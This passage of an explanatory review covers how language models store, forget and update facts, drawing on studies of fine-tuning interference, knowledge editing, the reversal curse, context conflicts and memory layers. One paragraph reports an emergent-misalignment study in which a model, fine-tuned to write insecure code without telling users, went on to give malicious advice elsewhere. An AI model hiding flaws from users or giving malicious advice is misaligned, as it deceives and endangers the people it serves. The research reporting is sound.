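However, when the model was trained only on known facts, its accuracy on facts it could barely recall before training fell from about 16% to about 5%. This accuracy hardly changed when the training data also included new facts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easily recalled facts makes the model worse at retrieving those it can barely recall.

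### Training only some of the layers

The researchers next froze some of the model's layers and trained the others on the same mixture of facts.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training | Untouched known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

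Training the attention layers taught the model how to answer without damaging what it knew. But the model learned hardly any new facts this way, so the result doesn't show that attention is a safe place to put them. When the researchers trained only part of each feed-forward layer, the model learned 24% of the new facts and got 88% of the untouched ones right. Damage increased with the amount of new information learned, whichever weights the researchers trained.

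Freezing the feed-forward layers is therefore useful for a developer who wants to change how a model answers and doesn't need it to learn anything new.

### Self-distillation

For developers who do want to add facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation, which penalises a model for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the format, and save a copy. Then they train it on the full mixture with the penalty

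$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \cdot \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the saved copy gives to token $i$, $q_i$ is the probability from the model in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero if the two agree. If the copy gives "Italy" 0.9 and "Greece" 0.1 while the new model gives each of them 0.5, the term is about 0.37.

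With this penalty, accuracy on untouched facts fell only about 2 points from its peak, to 91%, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts. The saved copy doesn't know the new facts, so the penalty pulls the model back towards the copy's wrong answers, but the ordinary training loss is strong enough to overcome this. A heavier penalty protected old facts better but slowed the learning of new ones.

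Limiting changes to the weights worked much less well. The best of the four such methods tested kept only 83% of the untouched facts. Applying the self-distillation penalty to just the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. Apparently, the model's ranking of plausible answers is what needs protecting.

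They also tried the method on 15,000 examples of ordinary instructions and replies, in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy after standard fine-tuning was 7.4 points below the highest reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. But standard fine-tuning lowered the model's original accuracy by only 2.6 points, and the test had just 229 questions, so training on ordinary instructions may do fairly little damage to old knowledge.

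### Three possible causes

Why should learning that one place is in Greece make a model forget that another is in Italy? Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations, which predict different things:

- The model runs out of capacity, so new facts push out old ones. Damage should then depend on how many facts it learns, whatever they are about.
- The model picks up a habit of answering. Training on facts it doesn't know rewards it for producing answers that nothing in its weights supports, and the habit spreads to other questions. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
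- New facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations. Damage should then depend on how much the new entries resemble the old.

To test these predictions, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by about 39 points, while training on identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

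They also made names of intermediate strangeness by replacing one or two tokens of each city-like name with tokens from identifiers. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's activations for each kind of name were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
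|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Replacing the countries with random labels made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the place names and hardly on the answers.

This is good evidence that the model did not run out of capacity in this experiment. If pretraining had already filled it, the identifiers should have caused damage too. A shortage was never very likely, since choosing one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a million such answers would fill well under 1% of the model.

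The evidence against the explanation that the model learns a habit of answering is less conclusive. A model could learn to guess only when a question looks a certain way, and questions about Loc_fcfb46ee don't look like questions about Milan. Gekhman and colleagues had favoured the habit explanation for damage that reached unrelated types of question, which similar names can't easily explain. They found that teaching the model to answer "I don't know" to unknown questions helped, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removes the new facts along with the reward for guessing.

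Changes inside the model are evidence for interference. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the activations for real places moved during training, and found a shift of about 5% as the model learned the question format, whichever names it was learning. The shift stayed there when the new names were identifiers, but grew to about 11% when they were city-like. Self-distillation kept it near 5% even with city-like names. The activations for real places also moved relative to one another, though less severely than in the rings that ROME's edits shattered.

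### How small pushes add up

The study explains interference by treating the model as one large memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$, and the memory adds together all the pairs:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^T,$$

where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $u_y^T W k_x$. A training step on a new fact, with subject $j$ and answer $a$, changes the memory by

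$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_a - \bar{u})\,k_j^T.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of the output directions weighted by the model's current probabilities. As the model becomes sure of the answer, $\bar{u}$ approaches $u_a$ and the changes die away, which explains why forgetting stops once the model has learned the new facts. For an old subject $h$, the score of answer $y$ moves by

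$$u_y^T \Delta W k_h = \eta\; u_y^T(u_a - \bar{u}) \cdot (k_j^T k_h).$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys, which also determined whether editing the Eiffel Tower's location changed the Louvre's. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly the model represents the two names.

A single push is usually too small to matter. Thousands of pushes in different directions partly cancel out, so their combined size grows with the square root of the summed squared overlaps, $S_h = \sum_j (k_j^T k_h)^2$. The model forgets a fact when the pushes exceed its margin $m_h$, which is the lead of the right answer over its closest rival. With $d$ the number of dimensions and $g$ a decreasing function,

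$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right).$$

This fits the finding that weakly held facts, which have small margins, are damaged most. It may also explain why self-distillation works better than limiting changes to the weights. Interference appears in the scores of competing answers. Self-distillation protects those scores directly, while a limit on the weights restricts harmful and harmless changes alike.

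The formula fits less well with the similarities from the table. A million identifiers at 0.45 would make $S_h$ about 200,000, compared with about 5,000 for 10,000 city-like names at 0.71. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they lowered the score by at most 4 points, while the names lowered it by about 10. Perhaps the activations for any two names are fairly similar, so 0.45 reflects little real overlap. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative and use it only to predict which kinds of facts cause more forgetting.

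### Losing sight of the name

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it learned earlier. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (November 2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained a model on facts about 2,000 of them. When they then fine-tuned it on questions about one attribute, such as university, using only people from the other 1,000, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the 2,000 people from the earlier training.

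Even a few unknown facts severely damaged the model's old knowledge if the training data contained no known facts about the same attribute. Adding known facts of that type prevented much of the damage. So the overall proportion of unknown facts in a dataset can be a poor guide to the risk.

The researchers measured how strongly the model attended to the person's name just before it answered. The more unknown facts it had trained on, the less it attended to the name and the more mistakes it made. This makes sense given how models recall facts. If less information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, the answer depends more on the rest of the question, which favours universities in general rather than the right one.

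Ending the training with a batch of known facts largely reversed the damage. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and attention to names recovered. The same examples helped less when mixed in throughout. The late batch also helped with attributes it didn't cover, so the model can't simply have relearned the answers. Much of the knowledge that seemed lost must still have been in the weights, but the model had become worse at using it.

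It is less clear that weaker attention causes the forgetting. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the output of the attention layers, the model forgot less about the attribute it was learning and about real-world facts, but in some tests its attention to names fell further than it had without the penalty. Another reason for doubt is that Kaplan and colleagues found as much forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward layers as when they trained the whole model. Forgetting therefore doesn't require changes to the attention weights, although altered vectors from the feed-forward layers could still redirect attention.

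The same study tested whether damage spreads through meaning or wording. The researchers trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, then tested them on variants of those tasks about known people.

| Test task compared with training task | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| The same task | 25.6 points |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 |
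| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 |

Wording mattered far more than meaning. If forgetting came from the model drawing conclusions from the new facts, one would expect the reverse.

### Interference or generalisation?

Training on a narrow set of examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly, in a way that interference doesn't explain. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In another 2025 study, models trained on outdated bird names answered other questions as if they were living in the past.

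These models seem to have generalised from their training examples. A single assumption, such as that the assistant is malicious or that the current date is far in the past, would explain both the examples and the new behaviour. Interference produces errors that no such assumption would explain. For example, Bergadena being in Greece doesn't imply that Milan is there too.

It is therefore useful to start with the wrong answers. If one assumption predicts most of them, including those on distant subjects, the model has probably generalised. Interference is more likely if the errors cluster around names or wordings that resemble the training data and don't fit together coherently.

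A better test is to change what the examples imply while keeping most of their wording. Betley and colleagues did this by having the user ask for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model trained on much the same code, but the broad misalignment didn't appear. Interference should be much less sensitive to such a change and more sensitive to a change of names, as it was when identifiers replaced city-like names.

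By these standards, priming looks more like interference. Learning that people associate vermilion with joy gives a model no sensible reason to conclude that sand, skin and polluted water are all vermilion. Rewriting the text to lead up to the word more gradually also reduced priming considerably, even though the claim stayed the same.

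## Can a model use a new fact as well as repeat it?

If you learn that a friend has moved from Paris to Rome, you stop inviting her to dinner in Paris, but you don't change your mind about where she was born. Understanding a fact includes working out what follows from it and leaving unrelated beliefs unchanged. Besides damaging unrelated facts, fine-tuning and knowledge editing often fail to teach a language model what follows from the new fact, even when the model can repeat the fact perfectly.

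### What ought to follow from a changed fact?

Researchers can't mark a model wrong without knowing what it should have concluded, which is often unclear. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve difficulties. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it make them both American or both Canadian? If it learns that the Moon is made of cheese, should it conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock? Even "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or context to show whether someone has moved the tower or someone is lying.

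It is also unclear whether models have beliefs to revise. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, define a belief as a state that is defective if it is false. Like Mollo and Millière on grounding, they argue that learning to predict text doesn't give a model such states but that training for truthful answers can. A model with beliefs should then be coherent. For example, one that gives a probability of 0.6 to both a statement and its negation is incoherent. If we penalise it by the squared distance from the truth, its penalty is $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$ whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to each would lower the penalty to 0.50 in either case.

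Hofweber and colleagues hold that a model's state after an edit can be coherent or incoherent, but they don't regard the edit itself as rational or irrational, because developers make it and the model isn't responding to evidence. Incoherence is also hard to interpret, because pretraining text contains contradictions and a model that contradicts itself may have learned that text well.

To have a definite standard for judging edits, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which, for example, a person's university determines how likely each occupation is. They trained a small model on it and used probability theory to calculate what should follow from each edit. When an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model learned the edit in essentially all cases but gave the right answer about the second fact only 1% of the time. In one case, changing a person's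 university should have changed their occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't update the occupation.

This standard is debatable. The calculation based a person's occupation entirely on her university, but someone who had often read that she was a producer would have little reason to doubt it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. The model also broke basic rules of logic before any edit. The 1% is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

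### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, focused more on cases with clear answers. They tested consequences within two steps of the edited fact, which they call ripple effects. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that relied on facts the model already stored. The table gives average results for ROME on GPT-2.

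| What the model should do | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Draw logical consequences | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | 26.5% |
| Combine the edit with facts about the new sibling | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's profession | 37.9% |
| Combine it with facts that lead to Prince | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling | 37.7% |
| Keep other facts about Prince | His mother is the same person as before | 37.6% |

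The last row is perhaps the most striking, because ROME does fairly well on the usual locality tests. Those tests ask about other subjects, but a model uses much the same key for every fact about Prince, so an edit to one fact can easily spoil the rest.

By contrast, edited models nearly always gave the new answer when the question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". When ROME failed on a larger model, LLaMA, the model gave its old answer only about a fifth of the time. In the other cases, its output was wrong, irrelevant or a statement that the answer was unknown. The edit had therefore usually disturbed the related facts without updating them.

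The best method Cohen and colleagues tested was to put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and leave the weights unchanged. LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average with this method than with ROME. These models are old, but the comparison is still useful because both methods used the same model.

### The reversal curse

Ordinary training can also teach a model facts that it can use in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order.

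| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers reversed the question, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that were trained on other facts in both orders.

Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities on a list. When Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents' names and asked for their famous children, it answered correctly 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, probably because people rarely write about her without mentioning him first.

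A likely explanation is that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but the training objective doesn't require the model to add information about A to its representation of B. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but someone who learns that the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova can usually say what Tereshkova is famous for.

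The reversal curse depends heavily on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed questions for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, compared with 0% for Llama. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. After learning many reversals, the small model that Nishi and colleagues trained on rings of entities easily handled ones it hadn't seen. GPT-4 could already easily reverse a fact in its prompt in 2023.

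### Edits that ignore the word "not"

By 2025, editing methods did very well on the standard tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, 2025) argue that much of this success comes from shortcuts. An edit might link the name "Danielle Darrieux" to the word "English" without changing what the model represents about her mother tongue, which was French. To test this, they edited models to give "English" as her mother tongue and then had them complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also ran the reverse test, in which they edited in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then prompted the models for what it is.

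The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the edited word. The ranges cover nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, after 2,000 edits.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

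In the last two columns, the edited word is always wrong. The result is less surprising because these methods change the model's output at the end of the subject's name, before the model has read "is" or "is not". Only later processing could take "not" into account, and the methods do nothing to ensure that it does.

The main results don't include unedited models, which is a serious gap. An unedited model might well continue "is not" with "French". If so, the model already handled "not" badly, and the edit only changed which word it gave. Liu and colleagues also say that every method collapses on every dataset, but on Wiki-Counterfact the models rarely gave the edited word after "is not".

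Their other test avoids negation by asking whether the new statement is true or false. After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B, the model gave the new answer to 93% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37% of the new statements true. Guessing would give about 50%, so the old facts probably still influenced its judgements. This result is better evidence of a superficial edit, because someone who believes that Darrieux's first language was English will also call that statement true.

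### Models that argue against the new fact

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can dispute an edit in that reasoning. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that take both images and text. In one example, the model received a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, along with the new "fact" that the photograph showed Brasenose College, Oxford. The model recognised the library in its reasoning and rejected the claim.

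The usual test doesn't show whether a model can use a new fact, because it feeds the model the desired answer token by token and checks whether each token was probable, so the model never reasons. Huang and colleagues let the models write freely and counted a success only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new fact. With a reasoning model called Vision-R1, one editing method scored 99 points lower on this test than on the usual one. Three methods that train new weights, including ordinary fine-tuning, left Vision-R1 unable to produce its reasoning in the required format.

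The disagreement was clearest when the researchers put the fact in the prompt without changing the weights. Vision-R1 succeeded 57.2% of the time when the picture was compatible with the new fact, but only 10.8% when the picture clearly contradicted it. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers without reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning, but that can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-VL has no built-in reasoning step either, and it resisted the new fact even more than Vision-R1 did.

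It would be odd to count these objections as a failure to understand. A person who saw a photograph of a famous Mexican library and read that it was an Oxford college would object too, and LLaVA's agreement hardly shows deeper understanding. The models did not do what the researchers wanted, but Hase and colleagues point out that an edit gives a model no reason to trust the new information.

Huang and colleagues also trained a model to accept a supplied fact when it conflicted with the picture. On questions that had a conflicting picture and needed several steps, the model used the new fact as a step in its reasoning 96.9% of the time, but its final answer was right only 40.8% of the time. Accepting a fact is evidently not enough to answer such questions correctly, perhaps because the model lacked the other facts it needed.

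### A metal that melts when cooled

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, provide the most direct comparison between stating a fact and using it. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, most of which conflict with common knowledge. One is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked five types of question that weren't in the training data:

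| Type | What the question asks | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How its response to cooling differs from an ordinary metal's | It would melt |

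Each answer received a strict grade and a lenient grade. Strict grading required the right answer to the question, while lenient grading also accepted a correct statement of the fact that didn't answer it. For instance, a model asked about the container that replies that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes only the lenient test. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model states a fact without using it.

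Some models were trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence of the fact and a contrast with what people usually believe. The gap was 26 to 28 points with repetition and 3 or 4 points with varied examples. Results were similar for both model sizes and for two ways of updating the weights.

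Eight times as much repetition didn't reliably improve the answers that required using the fact. Different wordings were apparently enough to make the fact usable, even without examples that taught the model the conclusions it would need. When O'Neill and colleagues used only varied questions that asked for the fact itself, the gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

The researchers then taught a model twenty facts in sequence and tested it on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, it answered 1% of the questions correctly when taught with repeated statements and 46% when taught with varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 3% and 37%.

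To find out why, they taught a model one fact and then ten more, and varied how they taught each part. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the model retained the first fact depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught the later ones. Teaching a fact with varied examples made it easier for the model to use but didn't protect it from later training. Varied examples of the later facts may have protected earlier ones only because they changed the weights less than the same number of training steps on one sentence. The study didn't control for this difference.

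Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases, the model had been taught a fact by repetition but ended up failing every question about it. Yet the original statement typically kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so the newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones. These results fit Dang and colleagues' finding that a late batch of known facts could restore apparently lost knowledge. The evidence is indirect, though, because O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

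Putting a fact in the prompt worked much better than training the model on it. The original model scored 91% under lenient grading when given the relevant fact, and 4% without it. After learning twenty facts from varied examples, a model using only its weights correctly answered about 46% of the application and composition questions about the earlier facts. When the researchers put each fact back in the prompt, it correctly answered 77% of these questions about all twenty. The training also did some general damage, as the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%.

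### A failure of understanding or of teaching?

Most of these failures seem to come from how researchers put the facts into the weights. Adding one sentence to the prompt helps a model much more than it would if the model didn't understand melting or what a sibling is. Changing the training examples or objective also removes much of the problem without giving the model new facts. If surgery made someone say that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, but they still took the Paris Metro to visit it, we would blame the surgery rather than their understanding of what a city is.

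Potemkin understanding is a different case, because the models studied had learned the concepts in ordinary training rather than through direct edits to their weights.

But the excuse is only partial, because understanding a subject normally includes being able to learn more about it. A person can usually do that from one sentence. A model can too while the sentence is in its prompt, but making the fact permanent takes many examples and may damage what it learned before. GPT-4's trouble with Mary Lee Pfeiffer also suggests that ordinary pretraining can leave a model with facts it can use only in the form people usually write them. For rare facts in particular, a correct answer to the obvious question is poor evidence that a model can do anything else with the fact.

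## Can facts be kept outside the shared weights?

New facts damage old ones largely because both use the same weights. Developers can reduce this damage by supplying facts in the prompt, by confining updates to a small part of the network, or by training a model from the start to look facts up. Each approach partly works, but none completely separates the facts a model stores from how it writes.

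### Facts in the prompt

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that still has Argentina as football's world champions, although Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches the web or a set of documents for passages that match the user's question and copies the best ones into the prompt. Attention can then carry "Spain" from a passage to the point where the answer begins. The weights don't change, so the model loses nothing it had stored, but it may still answer "Argentina".

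In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured how often models follow the prompt by putting a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered from memory and then received the false sentence as a new source, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. In this situation, all five models tested accepted the false answer less often for well-known subjects. Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 85% of obscure subjects and 54% of famous ones. Telling models to use their own knowledge lowered acceptance to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

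A high acceptance rate is useful when the passage is right and the stored fact is out of date. But these sentences were false, so the same figures show how easily a bad source can mislead a model.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to rely more on memory. The wording of the question could matter even more. With Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" added no evidence but changed how often the model gave the stored answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Inserting an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised acceptance of the claim from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by up to 39 points in the Ministral family.

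Facts that change or that people dispute may be the hardest for a prompt to override. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that being changeable or disputed predicted resistance to the prompt better than a fact's popularity did. If so, retrieval works least well for some of the facts where it is most needed. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata page as the measure and found no such effect, but most of those questions were about things that don't change, such as who wrote a book.

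A model can also have the right source and fail to use it. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and had it choose the person's occupation from 28 options. It was right only 55% of the time. In one case, it read about Anita's law office and made her a nurse. The researchers then changed the activations for the person's name to

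$$z = h_{\text{name}} + W h_{\text{biography}} + b,$$

where $h_{\text{name}}$ is the original vector for the name, $h_{\text{biography}}$ is the average of the model's own activations for the biographical sentence, and training sets $W$ and $b$. Accuracy rose to 71% although the model had received no new information about the person. GPT-J had apparently processed the sentence without properly connecting it to the name.

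Newer models follow a short sentence far more reliably, but longer sources still cause trouble, as Claude Opus 4.5's unsupported claims on HalluHard showed.

### Changing a few memory slots

Retrieval suits facts, but it is less clear how a model could retrieve a skill, such as better programming learned from its own mistakes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues therefore looked for a way to change the weights with less damage to what the model already knows.

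They replaced one feed-forward layer of a model with a memory layer, which contains a million pairs of keys and values, called slots. Unlike an ordinary feed-forward layer, it uses only the slots whose keys match the incoming vector best:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} s_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a slot's value and $s_i$ depends on how well its key matches. Each of the layer's four heads picks 32 slots per token.

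A batch of training text still uses thousands of slots, and some of these also help with grammar or other general tasks. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It ranks them with a formula from document search, known as TF-IDF:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \cdot \log\frac{1001}{n_i + 1}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of times the batch used slot $i$, and $n_i$ is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary web text used it. Suppose slot A accounts for 1% of the batch's lookups and 9 of the ordinary batches used it, while slot B accounts for 3% and 900 used it. A scores 0.046 and B scores 0.003, so A is the better slot to change. Training then updates only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots.

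The researchers taught models 1,000 trivia facts and tested them on a separate set of questions. Scores on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank correction to them. With sparse updates, scores fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well.

These percentages are relative to a low starting score of about 0.14 out of 1. The researchers also used a different rule to adjust the weights in the sparse method than in the other two, but sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three used the same rule.

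A memory layer alone wasn't enough to limit forgetting. Updating every slot the new facts used caused more forgetting, as did choosing slots only by how often the batch used them. Each fact also didn't have a single slot of its own. For the fact that the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* is Vienna, the question and its training sentences had 169 slots in common, although changing 25 was enough to teach the model the answer. Like AlphaEdit's projections, the method avoids whatever a sample of ordinary text uses, so its protection depends on what the sample covers.

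Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers in an existing Qwen model with half a billion weights. This damaged the model, so they first repaired it by training the new layers on general conversations. As an alternative to TF-IDF, they scored each slot $i$ by $p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the slot's share of use in the new text and $q_i$ its share in ordinary text. This score protected old knowledge better than TF-IDF when the model learned from one set of questions, but worse when it learned from another. Both sparse methods learned faster and did less damage than full fine-tuning, but neither study shows how well the approach works in large models.

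### Training a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues tried to keep specific facts from entering the weights. Researchers now call this design a limited-memory language model.

1. Another model marks specific facts in Wikipedia, such as Napoleon's date of birth.
2. Each fact goes into a database with an entity, a relation and a value: Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769.
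3. The pretraining text includes each lookup and its result, but the training penalty skips the result.
4. In use, the model writes a query, a program inserts the closest match from the database, and the model continues the sentence.

If $M$ is the set of positions that contain looked-up values, the penalty is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Training does not reward the model for predicting Napoleon's birthday, but the model still has to learn when a sentence needs a date and how to continue after one.

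In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written query with the model's activations at a special token, and the three-part facts with short pieces of text. They compared models with 360 million weights, all trained on Wikipedia. All scores except perplexity are out of 100.

| | Ordinary model | Model with store | Same model, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 14.0 | 10.5 | – |
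| Hard factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| Trivia questions | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy of biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Completing factual statements | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

The store made the model better at predicting text and much more accurate, while its scores on language-understanding tests stayed about the same. A version trained on web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. SimpleQA is designed to test what models have memorised, but this small model could look things up, while the much larger ones answered from memory.

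The model could still complete 27% of the statements with the store off, so some facts evidently remained in the weights. Its errors on questions about obscure subjects came mostly from retrieving the wrong entry, less often from failing to look something up, and very rarely from misusing a correct result.

Ordinary retrieval may still be better for some tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared a limited-memory model with a model that had retrieved Wikipedia articles in its prompt. The limited-memory model wrote more accurate biographies (23.9 versus 20.1) but was worse at completing factual statements (58.7 versus 75.8).

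A separate store makes facts easy to delete. After both teams removed the entries for a group of invented authors, a statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting system's answers about them and those of a system that had never had the information. Answers to other questions didn't get worse.

Changing a fact can mean changing more than one entry, because the store works like LOOK-UP. If someone updates the entry for Apple's chief executive, the entry for that person's employer doesn't change. The same fact may also appear in many entries, since the larger of Feldman and colleagues' stores has 2.2 billion entries taken from documents.

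### Engram

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's Engram, which puts the store inside the network. At each position, the last two or three tokens select vectors from a large learned table. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of this information the model adds to its activations, and should be near zero when the information doesn't fit the context. When one ordinary model processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", it took about six layers to get from representing Wales the country to representing Diana, whereas Engram can look up "Princess of Wales" directly.

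The researchers compared Engram with a model of the same size and computation per token. Engram raised the score on a broad reasoning test from 50.9% to 55.9%, but on trivia questions only from 48.8% to 50.7%. The researchers suggest that looking up common phrases leaves more layers free for reasoning. Layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled layer 12 of the other model.

With the table switched off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. This suggests that the table holds much of what the model needs to recall facts, though switching off any part a model has always relied on could disrupt the model.

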